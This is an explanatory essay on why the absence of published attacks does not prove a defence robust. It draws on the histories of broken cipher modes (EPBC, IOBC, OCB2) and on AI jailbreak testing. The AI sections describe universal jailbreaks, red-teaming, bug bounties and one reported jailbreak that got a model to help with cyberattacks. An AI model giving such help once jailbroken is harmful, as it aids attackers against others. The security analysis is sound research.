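# Does the absence of published attacks show that an AI safeguard is robust? A comparison with cryptographic modes that later failed

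## What does it mean to say that no attack is known?

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep messages private and unaltered even when an attacker can intercept them. Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude have a similar but newer problem. They add safeguards meant to stop the models from giving harmful help, and some users try to get round them. In both fields, people who cannot test a defence themselves tend to ask whether anyone has published an attack on it. If nobody has, the defence looks strong. How far that inference holds depends on why no attack has been published.

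### Altering a message without reading it

A block cipher is a keyed function that encrypts one fixed-length block of data. AES, the current US standard, works on 128-bit blocks, or 16 characters of ordinary text; the older Triple-DES works on 64-bit blocks. Most messages are longer, so applications need a mode of operation, a rule for using the cipher on a message of many blocks. Modes often do not behave like a very wide block cipher, where damage to the ciphertext (the encrypted text) would turn the plaintext (the original message) into garbage. Many users expect them to, as Mouha and Dworkin (2023) observe in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a review for the US standards agency NIST.

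Suppose a clerk sends the message PAY 0100 TO ANNA, which happens to fill one AES block exactly. In counter mode, one of the standard modes, the sender runs a counter through the cipher to get a stream of random-looking bits, S. The sender then combines S with the plaintext P by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

C = P ⊕ S

The receiver generates the same stream S and computes C ⊕ S, which gives back P. Suppose an attacker on the network, who knows the message format but not the key, flips two bits in the fifth character of the ciphertext. If D is the pattern of flipped bits, the receiver computes (C ⊕ D) ⊕ S = P ⊕ D, so exactly those two bits change in the plaintext. In the usual character coding, "0" and "9" differ in exactly two bits, so the attacker can change one into the other without breaking the cipher, and the receiver reads PAY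 9100 TO ANNA.

Designers long assumed that some other modes were safer in this respect, because a flipped bit there scrambles at least one whole block, and they expected a simple checksum inside the message to detect the damage. Mouha and Dworkin describe an attack on an early version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, in which such a checksum failed to detect it.

The remedy is authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also lets the receiver detect tampering. NIST's *Authentication for Confidentiality Modes* recommends a single mode that does both as the default, since encryption alone gives no assurance that data are unaltered or come from their supposed source. Typically the sender attaches a tag, a short string computed from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the two differ. Some designs from the 1990s needed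 less computation because they had no separate tag. Instead, the sender put a fixed block at the end of the message, and the receiver checked that it was intact after decryption.

A forgery is a ciphertext that was made without the key but passes the receiver's check that it is genuine. It counts as a forgery even if the attacker cannot read it and part of it decrypts to nonsense.

### What the attacker has, and what the attack costs

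In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker holds some ciphertext and knows part of the text behind it, perhaps because every message opens with the same header. *Integrity-protecting block cipher modes* (Mitchell, 2024) describes one against PES-PCBC, a mode from 1996, in which a single intercepted message and one known block of its plaintext are enough for a forgery that is certain to pass. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker gets the sender to encrypt text the attacker has chosen. Mouha and Dworkin cite BEAST, a practical attack on the protocols that protect web traffic, as a case where the attacker could do this.

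The claim that no attack is known is incomplete without a threat model, a description of what attackers want, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. For example, a cryptographic mode may resist every attacker who can only eavesdrop but fail against one who can choose a few messages.

A claim that no attack is known should also specify how much computation an attack may use. Cryptographers measure this work in powers of two, because each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys to try. In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *What Qualifies as a "Computationally Infeasible" Attack?*, Mike Rosulek explains that a scheme has "n-bit security" if the best known attack takes 2^n steps. The security level therefore depends on the attacks people have found so far, and it drops when somebody finds a better one.

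2^32 is about 4.3 billion, and 2^64 is about 18 billion billion. How practical that many trials are depends heavily on where the attacker makes them. Mouha and Dworkin point out that a guessed tag is useless until the device holding the key has checked it, whereas an attacker searching for the key can work offline after collecting a few pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. The speeds in this table are round numbers chosen for illustration.

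| Number of trials | Sent to a receiver that checks 1,000 a second | Run offline at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^32 | 50 days | 4 seconds |
| 2^64 | 585 million years | 585 years |
| 2^128 | about 10^28 years | about 10^22 years |

A thousand such machines would cut the 585 years to seven months. In 2017, after about 2^63 evaluations, researchers found two inputs with the same output for SHA-1, a widely used hash function (a function that condenses data to a short fingerprint). Rosulek quotes an estimate that the same work would have cost $560,000 on Amazon's cloud at normal prices and $110,000 at off-peak prices. A government or a large company could therefore afford an offline attack of 2^64 steps, but nobody could carry out one of 2^128 steps.

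Sometimes the limit is the amount of data encrypted. With n-bit blocks, two blocks are likely to match after about 2^(n/2) of them, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. In several standard modes, these matches leak information. Triple-DES reaches that point after 2^32 blocks, or only 32 gibibytes, and an attack called Sweet32 exploited this in practice. AES reaches it after 2^64 blocks, or 256 exbibytes, which would take about 187 years to send at 400 gigabits a second.

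Cryptographers also publish certificational attacks, which require too many resources to use in practice but still show that a scheme is weaker than it should be. Mitchell gives an example that forges messages in any mode with a particular design, using roughly 2^(n/2) chosen messages. Mitchell concedes that the attack is unlikely to be realistic, but it sets an upper limit on the security any such design can offer. People who call a scheme unbroken do not always say whether they mean that it has no published attack or only that it has no practical one.

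### Safeguards and jailbreaks

An AI model trained on much of the world's text learns dangerous knowledge along with the rest. The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension called adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and then train it to handle them. The method needs specific examples of failure, so the defence tends to lag behind attackers' latest discoveries.

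Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters screen what the user types and what the model produces, and can block either. The company may also monitor the system in use by logging conversations, scanning the model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, or banning accounts that keep probing. Developers increasingly combine these safeguards, but they depend on the company running the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

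A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A single success may be luck, so testers care more about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks. Each test sets its own threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires a universal jailbreak to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term more loosely for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. A model with no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's standard could still have many jailbreaks that work on half the requests, or on only one.

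There are two main ways to search for jailbreaks. In red-teaming, authorised testers try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. AISI does this in partnership with the leading companies, and by the time of its report it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws to it.

Neither kind of search yields anything like a security level in bits. Safeguards have no key whose length determines how much work brute force takes, so testers measure effort directly. AISI counts the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend. Both figures depend on who is attacking. FAR.AI reports that for some models, people with real jailbreaking expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

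### Four situations behind the same silence

When nobody can point to a published attack that works, any of the following may be true.

- Nobody competent looked. Recacha published a mode called IOBC in Spanish in 1996, and by Mitchell's account no further discussion of it appeared until an English translation became available in about 2013, the year in which Mitchell published forgery attacks on it.
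- People looked and found nothing. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in its tests of four leading models and found no universal jailbreak in two of them, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as "not a certificate of safety".
- Someone found an attack and did not publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote the terms of an Anthropic bounty programme, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them.
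- Someone published an attack that does not work. Mitchell published an attack on a mode called EPBC in 2007, and eight years later Di and colleagues showed that it fails.

A failed attack is, if anything, easier to mistake for a success when the target is an AI model. Somebody has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, whereas a forged ciphertext succeeds only if it passes the receiver's check. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an account of an interview with FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, academic researchers commonly counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply opened with a phrase of agreement. OpenAI now trains models to agree and then leave out the dangerous part, so a question about building explosives may return a list of licensed pyrotechnicians, which the old scoring would count as a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI instead checks whether the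 reply really complies, whether it serves the attacker's goal, and how much of the needed content it contains.

The same system can also be in two of these situations, depending on whose search we consider. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. Five days after FAR.AI announced that result, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks.

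An outsider usually has only the published record to go on, and it can make a system look stronger or weaker than it is. An engineer comparing IOBC with EPBC in 2010 would have found one published attack on EPBC and none on IOBC, and might reasonably have chosen IOBC. But IOBC had no published attacks because few people had read about it, and the attack on EPBC was mistaken. Somebody deciding today whether to trust an AI safeguard with no published jailbreak is in much the same position, and would need to find out from outside the company which of the four situations applies.

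## What happened to EPBC between 1997 and 2024?

EPBC (Efficient Error-Propagating Block Chaining) is one of the two modes the engineer would have been comparing. André Zúquete and Paulo Guedes presented it at a conference in Cirencester, England, in December 1997. The mode has not changed since then, but the published verdict on it has changed three times.

### Making damage spread to the last block

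Zúquete and Guedes designed EPBC to avoid processing every block twice, which computing a separate tag required. EPBC instead ends each message with a fixed block, and any damage to the message should spread forward and corrupt that block. In the designers' speed tests, EPBC ran 6 to 11 times as fast as a common combination of an encryption mode and a hash function.

The damage spreads through two internal values, F and G, which the sender computes for each block and never transmits. For block number i, with plaintext P and ciphertext C, the steps are:

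Gᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ Fᵢ₋₁

Fᵢ = E(Gᵢ)

Cᵢ = Fᵢ ⊕ g(Gᵢ₋₁)

Here E is the block cipher with its secret key, and g is a fixed, public mixing function. The sender combines the plaintext with the previous F, encrypts the result, and masks the output with g applied to the previous G. The first block uses two secret starting values in place of the previous F and G. The receiver reverses these steps, but needs the correct F and G from the block before. If an attacker changes one block, the receiver gets the wrong F and G for that block and every later one.

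The function g splits a block into a left half and a right half. It then takes the bits in pairs, one from each half, and replaces each pair according to a simple rule:

| Pair going in | Pair coming out |
|---|---|
| 00 | 10 |
| 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 |

The function g never outputs the pair 01, and it maps both 00 and 11 to 10, so nobody can reliably reverse it. Zúquete and Guedes had modelled EPBC closely on Recacha's IOBC, whose reversible g forced Recacha to limit the length of messages. They deliberately made EPBC's g irreversible to remove that limit, and they claimed that EPBC, unlike IOBC, was not open to any known-plaintext attack.

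Some cryptographers already knew of a weakness in schemes that end each message with a fixed block. If the block is public and an attacker persuades the sender to encrypt a message that contains it somewhere in the middle, the attacker can cut off everything after that point, and the receiver will accept what is left. Mitchell (2013), in *Analysing the IOBC Authenticated Encryption Mode*, calls this "part of the cryptographic folklore" and credits Bart Preneel with pointing it out to him in the late 1990s. The sender can prevent the attack by keeping the final block secret or by refusing to encrypt messages that contain it. EPBC users who took neither precaution were therefore always vulnerable to an attacker who could choose the plaintext, and the later argument about EPBC concerned attackers who know some of it.

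### The attack that did not work

For ten years nobody published an attack on EPBC. In 2007 Mitchell, in *Cryptanalysis of the EPBC authenticated encryption mode*, claimed a forgery that needed only known plaintext. The attacker first works out the hidden internal values at some point in a message, then uses them to splice together a new message that ends in the right block. The splicing step is sound, and Mitchell used the same method again in 2013 against IOBC, but the first step contains a mistake.

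The first stage works on one pair of bits at a time. Each pair in F has four possible values. The attacker knows C, which is F combined with an output of g, and g never outputs 01, so the attacker can rule out one of the four. Combining the other three with the known plaintext gives three candidates for the same pair in the next G. The attacker then applies g to these candidates. If they include both 00 and 11, g maps those two to the same output, and only two candidates remain. According to Mitchell, this happens half the time. The attacker repeats the process with the next known ciphertext, using two blocks of the message in each round.

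Mitchell needed to reduce the candidates to one. There are six ways to pick two candidates out of four, and g merges only one of these pairs, 00 with 11. Once two candidates remained, he therefore gave each round a 1 in 6 chance of reducing them to one. He calculated that after 30 rounds the attacker would know a given pair of bits with 99.2% probability, and all 64 pairs of a 128-bit block with 61% probability. After 50 rounds, the probability of knowing all 64 would be 98.7%. An attacker who knew the last 80 blocks (about 1,300 characters) of each of two messages would almost certainly be able to forge a third, and the computation would be "completely trivial". Mitchell judged EPBC "unacceptably weak".

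In January 2015, Di, Simpson and colleagues showed in a four-page paper, *Correcting flaws in Mitchell's analysis of EPBC*, that Mitchell's attack is no better than brute force against the integrity check. An attacker would do just as well to keep sending altered messages until one happened to end in the right block. As Mitchell later summarised their argument, once two candidates remain for a pair of bits, two will always remain.

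Mitchell's table for g shows why the 1 in 6 was wrong. When g reduces three candidates to two, the survivors are either 10 and 11 or 00 and 10, and in both cases they differ in only one bit. The attacker then combines both survivors with the same known bits, so they still differ in only one bit. But g can merge only 00 and 11, which differ in both bits. It therefore produces two different outputs, again differing in one bit, and the next round starts from the same position. Mitchell had treated the two survivors as a random pick from the six combinations, but the combination of 00 and 11 could never come up. For a 128-bit block, the attacker is left with at least two candidates for each of the 64 pairs of bits, or at least 2^64 in total, however much plaintext is available.

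The mistake is subtle, but an experiment would have exposed it. Mitchell calculated his success rates by multiplying out a matrix of probabilities, and he reports no attempt to forge an actual EPBC message. By his own account of the work required, an attempt would have been a small job for any computer. The anonymous referees, whom Mitchell thanks for their comments, also missed the error.

Nobody published a correction for seven years, and in the meantime the claim appeared in other work. In his 2013 paper on IOBC, Mitchell listed EPBC as a mode he had already broken. As far as he knew, that left IOBC as the only mode of its kind that nobody had shown to be open to forgery. He wrote that his attack on IOBC brought the chapter "to a tidy close".

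### The attack that did

After 2015 EPBC again had no known serious attack. Di and colleagues had looked for another but could suggest only brute force. In 2024 Mitchell accepted their correction and remarked that EPBC might therefore be secure after all, but he then broke it with a different attack.

The new attack builds on an old one against PES-PCBC, the mode that Zúquete and Guedes published in 1996. PES-PCBC has the same structure as EPBC but without g. An attacker can insert one extra ciphertext block into a genuine message, chosen to return the receiver's two internal values to what they were one block earlier. The attacker then replays the rest of the genuine message, and the receiver decrypts it correctly and finds the right final block. In PES-PCBC the extra block is easy to make, because a known plaintext block can be used unchanged.

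In EPBC, g complicates the attack because the attacker has to apply a correction to the extra block that depends on an internal value they cannot see. If the correction were completely random, an attacker facing 128-bit blocks would have 2^128 possibilities to try. Mitchell found that it is much less random. One half of the correction determines the other, so the attacker only has to guess 64 bits, and each of those bits takes one of its two values about three times in four. An attacker who tries only the likeliest combinations still has a better than even chance of success.

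| | 64-bit blocks | 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack on EPBC: forged messages the attacker sends to the receiver | 2^23.8 (15 million) | 2^49.3 (about 710 trillion) |
| General attack on any mode with this structure: chosen messages the sender encrypts | 2^32 (4.3 billion) | 2^64 (18 billion billion) |

The general attack is certificational and already limited any design of this type, whatever its g. Mitchell's 2024 attack takes nearly 300 times fewer trials than the general attack for 64-bit blocks and about 26,000 times fewer for 128-bit blocks. The comparison is somewhat inexact because the two attacks use different kinds of trials. The general attack needs a sender who will encrypt billions of messages chosen by the attacker, while Mitchell's needs one genuine message, one known block of its plaintext, and a receiver who keeps checking forgeries after millions have failed.

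The severity of the 2024 attack depends on the block size. With 64-bit blocks, the usual size when EPBC appeared, it takes 2^23.8 trials, or about four hours if the receiver checks 1,000 messages a second. That makes it practical against any system that doesn't cut off a sender after repeated failures. With AES, the attack is itself closer to a certificational one, because 2^49.3 trials at the same speed would take more than 20,000 years. Extra computers would not help, because every guess has to go to the receiver.

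The literature therefore overstated EPBC's security at some times and understated it at others. From 1997 to 2007, a reader would have found only the designers' claim that known-plaintext attacks did not apply, yet the 2024 attack is a known-plaintext attack. From 2007 to 2015, the reader would have learned that anyone with a few pages of known text could forge messages with almost no effort, which greatly overstated the weakness. After 2015, the literature again made EPBC look more secure than it was. Someone who revised their view with each new paper would have been mistaken the whole time. The 2007 paper would have led them to the right decision, but it would have made their estimate of the effort an attack requires less accurate.

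That decision, to avoid EPBC, never really depended on the forgery. In 2007 Mitchell also advised readers to use only modes with robust evidence for their security, meaning a few newer ones with security proofs. EPBC had no such evidence at any point between 1997 and 2024. An engineer who asked only whether an attack was known would have changed their mind three times in that period, while one who required positive evidence of strength would have rejected EPBC throughout.

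### The related modes

Four other modes share EPBC's ancestry, and the time each one lasted varied a great deal.

| Mode | Made public | First working attack published | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PES-PCBC | 1996 | 1997 | One message and two known blocks of its plaintext |
| IOBC | 1996, in Spanish | 2013 | About 2^22 attempts with 64-bit blocks, 2^42 with 128-bit blocks |
| EPBC | 1997 | 2024 | About 2^23.8 attempts with 64-bit blocks, 2^49.3 with 128-bit blocks |
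| IOC | 2013 | 2014 | One chosen message |
| ++AE | 2014 | 2016 | A change to a bit that the receiver never checks |

Zúquete and Guedes described an attack on their own mode, PES-PCBC, about a year after proposing it, in the paper that introduced EPBC. Mitchell's 2024 version of the attack needs one known block instead of two.

Its designer's account explains most of why IOBC lasted 17 years. In *IOBC explained*, Recacha (2011) recalls that he invented the mode for his doctoral thesis and presented it at a Spanish cryptography meeting in Valladolid in 1996. That same year he left academia for a job in telecommunications and gave up this line of work. In 2011 he started a blog to give IOBC a wider audience and posted English translations of his slides and conference paper there. Before then, even a specialist could have trouble reading about IOBC. When Mitchell analysed EPBC in 2007, he noted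 that the 1996 paper did "not appear to be readily available" and had to rely on a brief description by Zúquete and Guedes.

Mitchell broke IOBC quickly once he had the translation. Recacha had foreseen the general danger. For 64-bit blocks, IOBC's function g splits the block into pieces of 31 and 33 bits and rotates each by one place. After 1,023 applications (31 × 33), every bit is back where it started, which lets an attacker who knows the plaintext remove a section from the middle of a message without affecting the end. Each application corresponds to two blocks of message, so Recacha limited messages to 2,047 blocks, too short for this attack.

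Mitchell noticed that g nearly returns to its starting point much sooner. After 341 applications, the 31-bit piece is back in place and the 33-bit piece is off by 11 places, a third of its length. The shift makes no difference if the 33-bit piece is the same 11 bits repeated three times, which has a chance of 2^-22, or about one in 4 million. An attacker can therefore remove 682 blocks from a message, adjust the block after the gap, and have that chance of the receiver accepting the result. With one or two thousand long messages, the attacker can make enough different attempts that one is likely to succeed.

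In 1996 Recacha had put the chance of a successful forgery at 2^-32 for blocks of this size, about a thousand times lower. He called the new result "a little bit disappointing", said he had enjoyed discussing the details with Mitchell, and promised to win the next round.

Recacha made two more attempts, and this time he sent his designs to people who were looking for flaws. In 2013 he submitted IOC to NIST as an authenticated encryption mode for devices with little computing power. *Breaking the IOC Authenticated Encryption Mode* (Bottinelli, Reyhanitabar and Vaudenay, 2014) described a forgery that needs one chosen message, takes a small, constant amount of time, and fails with a probability of only 3 × 2^-n, where n is the block length. Recacha then proposed a successor, *++AE v1* (2014), for CAESAR, an international competition for authenticated encryption schemes. The new mode added only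 four sums per block and one extra use of the cipher per message. The first attacks on it appeared in 2016. *A fundamental flaw in the ++AE authenticated encryption mode* (Qahur Al Mahri, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) reported that the mode fails to verify the most significant bit of any plaintext block.

IOC and ++AE were probably broken quickly in large part because more people read them, but the attacks also suggest that both modes were weaker than IOBC. A forgery that takes one message is a much worse failure than one that takes 4 million attempts, and it may have been easier to find. IOBC is better evidence for the role of attention, because it was broken in the first published analysis by anyone outside the small group that had designed these modes.

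By the figures in the table, EPBC is somewhat harder to forge than IOBC, as Zúquete and Guedes had said. It also lasted the longest of the five modes. But with 64-bit blocks, an attacker needs about four times as much effort, and that difference can't easily explain another decade of survival.

### How few people had looked

Mitchell's 2024 history cites only two earlier analyses of EPBC by anyone other than its designers: his own mistaken attack, and the 2015 correction by Di and four co-authors. That makes six people in 27 years, plus some anonymous referees. Thirteen people, including the three designers, wrote all the papers he cites on the five modes. Four of the five who corrected Mitchell also helped to break ++AE.

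Others had little reason to join them. By 2013 Mitchell considered this way of combining secrecy with protection against tampering out of date, and he conceded that breaking IOBC was "arguably not a major development". A cryptographer could expect more credit for breaking something that people used. Mitchell published the paper that finally broke EPBC in a volume celebrating the life and work of Ed Dawson, who co-wrote the 2015 correction. Without that occasion, Mitchell might not have returned to the subject.

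One of the problems he reported in 2024 could be found by reading the design carefully, without any cryptanalysis. Zúquete and Guedes required the two starting values to be secret and different from each other, but did not require new ones for each message. If a sender reuses them, two messages that begin with the same plaintext block also begin with the same ciphertext block, so an eavesdropper learns that they begin alike.

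The forgery did not need any new mathematics either. Mitchell presents its first step as a simple generalisation of an attack on PES-PCBC that Zúquete and Guedes had outlined in the paper that introduced EPBC. The rest is counting how many values the unknown correction is likely to take. A reader of the 1997 paper could in principle have found the attack soon after publication, but it was not so obvious in practice. Di and colleagues studied EPBC closely enough to find a subtle error in someone else's analysis, yet saw no way to break the mode. Mitchell worked on EPBC in 2007 and on its closest relative in 2013, and missed the attack both times.

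## Can a scheme with a security proof fail too?

EPBC had no security proof, but a later mode called OCB2 did. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 and its proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. An engineer who took Mitchell's advice to prefer modes with proofs might well have chosen it. In 2018 two researchers showed that an attacker who can get a sender to encrypt one suitable short message can then forge another with certainty and almost no computation.

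### How a security proof works

A security proof for a mode shows that anyone who could break the mode could also break the block cipher inside it. The cryptographer first defines a break in terms of a game. In the usual game for authenticated encryption, an attacker interacts with one of two systems and has to work out which. The real system holds a secret key, encrypts any message the attacker submits, and decrypts any ciphertext that passes its check. The ideal system answers every message with random bits and rejects every ciphertext the attacker makes up. An attacker who could learn something from a ciphertext, or forge one, could tell the two apart. The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "real" when facing the real system, minus the probability of giving that answer when facing the ideal one.

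A security proof for a mode usually depends on the assumption that no attacker with realistic resources can distinguish the block cipher, used with a secret key, from a random shuffle of all possible blocks. Nobody has proved this for AES.

The cryptographer then shows how to turn any attacker A on the mode into an attacker B on the cipher. B runs A as a subroutine and answers its requests as the mode would, using something that is either the cipher or a random shuffle. If A does better than it could against a random shuffle, B concludes that it was given the cipher. So if no B can tell the cipher from a random shuffle, no A can do much better than chance against the mode.

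The last step is to calculate how much luck allows. For OCB3, a later version of OCB2, Liénardy and Lafitte, in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, give a bound that has the following form:

Advantage of A ≤ 6(s + 2q)²/2^n + 1.1f/2^t + advantage of B

Here n is the block length in bits, s the total number of blocks, q the number of requests the attacker makes, f the number of those that are attempted forgeries, and t the tag length in bits. The middle term covers the chance of guessing the tag. With a 64-bit tag, a million attempts have at most about a 1 in 17 trillion chance of success.

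The first term covers birthday matches, since s blocks form about s²/2 pairs. For AES, where n is 128, it grows as follows (leaving out 2q, which hardly matters when messages are long):

| Data processed under one key | Blocks | First term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tebibytes | 2^40 | 1 in 47 trillion |
| 16 pebibytes | 2^50 | 1 in 45 million |
| 16 exbibytes | 2^60 | 1 in 43 |
| 105 exbibytes | 2^62.7 | 1, so no guarantee |

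Roughly a thousand times more data makes the bound a million times worse. With 64-bit blocks, the same formula would guarantee nothing after 13 gibibytes. These limits are more than caution in the proofs, since *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (Minematsu, 2018) points to published attacks on OCB that work at about 2^(n/2) blocks.

Nobody can calculate the last term, the advantage of B. Engineers treat it as tiny because decades of cryptanalysis have not broken AES. A proof therefore still depends on the absence of known attacks, but a great many people have tried to break AES, whereas hardly anyone had analysed EPBC.

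### The gap in the proof of OCB2

OCB2 needs about one use of the cipher per block, so it protects against tampering with almost no extra computation. EPBC's designers wanted the same efficiency, but OCB2 and its relatives got far more attention than EPBC. Researchers showed what happens at the birthday limit and when careless users repeat a nonce, a number that should be different for every message. In 2013 Aoki and Yasuda published a new security argument for OCB under a weaker assumption, but they also missed the problem.

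Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu of NEC were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes when they noticed a small flaw. They believed OCB2 was secure, so they tried to repair the proof. After several attempts, they found forgeries instead, which they confirmed on a reference implementation (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*).

The crack concerns a component called XEX*. OCB2 combines each block M with a mask D, which depends on the secret key, the nonce and the block's position in the message. It does so in one of two ways, where E is the block cipher:

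XE: C = E(M ⊕ D)

XEX: C = E(M ⊕ D) ⊕ D

XE saves one operation over XEX but gives weaker protection. XEX* combines the two, and Rogaway proved it secure as long as users never decrypt with XE and never use the same mask for both XE and XEX.

OCB2 uses XE for the last block of a message and XEX for every other block. Within one message this is safe, because each position has its own mask. But an attacker who sees a genuine two-block message can send the receiver a one-block forgery with the same nonce. The sender processed block 1 with XEX. In the forgery, block 1 is also the last block, so the receiver processes it with XE, using the same mask. This breaks the second rule, so the proof for XEX* no longer applies.

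The proof of OCB2 had two main parts. One showed that XEX* is secure under its rules, and the other showed that OCB2 is secure if its component behaves ideally. The proof lacked an argument that OCB2 follows the rules for XEX* whatever an attacker sends, and the attack came from this gap rather than from either part. Minematsu notes that the 2004 paper touched on this step only briefly, with a remark about intuition. The paper's definition of forgery may also have helped to hide the problem. Under that definition, the forged message was checked outside the security game, so the proof did not track the decryption that breaks the rules.

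The attack does not work on OCB1 or OCB3. OCB1 also uses XE for the last block but generates its mask separately. OCB3 uses XEX when the last block is full, and XE with a separate mask when it is not. Repairing OCB2 would have added one exclusive-or per message, but the repaired version would have been incompatible with existing OCB2 software.

The attack in the first report did not break the secrecy of messages. About two weeks after the report appeared, Bertram Poettering announced an attack that did, and three days later Tetsu Iwata announced one that recovers the full plaintext. The four researchers combined their results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), which describes practical attacks that forge any message the attacker chooses and decrypt intercepted messages. The attacks work whichever block cipher OCB2 uses, so a stronger one would not help.

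In January 2019 the responsible ISO working group published a statement on the weakness, saying that nobody should use OCB2 any longer, and the process of removing it from the standard began. Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying" and noted that Rogaway had already been recommending OCB3 for years. In 2021 Rogaway and his co-designer Krovetz published a paper on the design and evolution of OCB, with a security theorem for OCB3.

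That theorem also needed a correction. In 2023 Liénardy and Lafitte pointed out that one step of the proof excludes a case that can arise when a nonce is shorter than 6 bits. Both the theorem and the specification allow such nonces. With an empty nonce, a single forgery attempt succeeds one time in eight, but the theorem's upper bound is about 1 in 2^121. An attacker can also use short nonces to learn an internal value and, with it, break both secrecy and authenticity until the key changes. The flaw doesn't affect systems that use the recommended 12-byte nonces, and requiring a minimum nonce length fixes it.

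OCB2 lasted 14 years, about half as long as EPBC, so having a proof did not guarantee that it would last longer. But Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw by checking that proof, which set out what had to be true for the mode to be secure. EPBC's designers had given readers no comparable argument.

### How much a proof should count for

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticised security proofs since the 2000s. *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style often leads to papers that are "confusing and misleading". In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they prefer the word "argument" to "proof", which they say suggests complete certainty to outsiders and may discourage specialists from looking further.

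Koblitz and Menezes list ten major proofs that contained errors, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. Going by the dates in the list, each error was made public 2 to 11 years after the proof. They blame the way cryptographers publish, because authors and reviewers work to conference deadlines and proofs are often in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. A longer list of flawed proofs includes the one for PAE, an authenticated encryption scheme. Mridul Nandi and a co-author showed that PAE was completely insecure, and a modified version followed.

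An error in a proof does not always mean the scheme is broken. GCM, a mode that NIST recommends, is also among the ten. In 2012 Iwata and two colleagues found the error and repaired the proof, and GCM remained in wide use. Koblitz and Menezes accept that errors are often repairable, but they want engineers to assume the worst until someone repairs the proof.

Koblitz and Menezes also object to how people read correct proofs. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a method of computing tags with a hash function, and concluded that with SHA-1 it was secure for up to about 2^60 requests. His proof turned an attacker on NMAC into an attacker on the hash function, but the second attacker needed advice that exists mathematically but nobody could feasibly find. They argue that the hash function must then also resist attackers who have such advice, and that this is a much stronger requirement.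 They calculate that the proof guarantees security for at most 2^30 requests, about a billion times fewer. Bellare replied that proofs with concrete numbers have always allowed for such attackers, and that he had assumed readers knew this.

The critics Koblitz and Menezes also report a broader defense of security proofs. Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell and Oded Goldreich credit rigorous proofs with turning cryptography "from an art to a science" and say that designers without a proof have only rules of thumb. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on that point. They grant that proofs rule out whole classes of attack and force designers to be precise, and that a step the designer cannot prove may point to a real weakness.

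The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Bellare and Rogaway themselves warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable". The failure of OCB2 supports the critics' view that a published proof should count for less until outsiders have checked it line by line, but it gives no reason to prefer a mode without a proof. Minematsu concluded that the quality of proofs matters, and that active checking by third parties matters even more.

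### Attacks that the definition leaves out

A scheme with an error-free proof can still fail to protect users, because the proof covers only the attacks included in its security definition. *Another Look at Security Definitions* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2011) found that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack.

TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, was successfully attacked more than once despite a security proof. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with a tag was secure, and he assured readers that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that fills the last block of a message, and it assumed a fresh random starting value for each packet. Attackers later exploited both differences. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues recovered plaintext by sending altered ciphertexts and observing whether the receiver rejected them because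 of the padding or the tag. In 2011 the BEAST attack exploited TLS 1.0's use of the last block of one packet as the starting value for the next.

By then a revised version of TLS had removed most of the variation in how long a receiver took to reject bad messages. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the revised method secure, on the condition that a receiver never reveals why it rejected a message. Two years later Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan recovered plaintext by measuring the small variation that remained. The 2011 proof was correct, and Paterson and his colleagues had warned that it might not apply if receivers leaked the reason for a rejection.

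A scheme with a security proof can also fail because the proof simplifies the system. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell gave what he called a rigorous proof for the way Bluetooth devices agree on a key. Each device sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve. In the proof, the users' final check covers both coordinates, but real Bluetooth devices checked only one. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker who alters the unchecked coordinate learns the key in a quarter of attempts.

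### Assumptions that turn out to be weaker

The remaining risk is that the assumption is false. Koblitz and Menezes collect about ten cases of this, mostly involving new problems that few people had studied. In one, researchers recovered keys in a few seconds from a scheme designed to withstand an attack of 2^128 steps.

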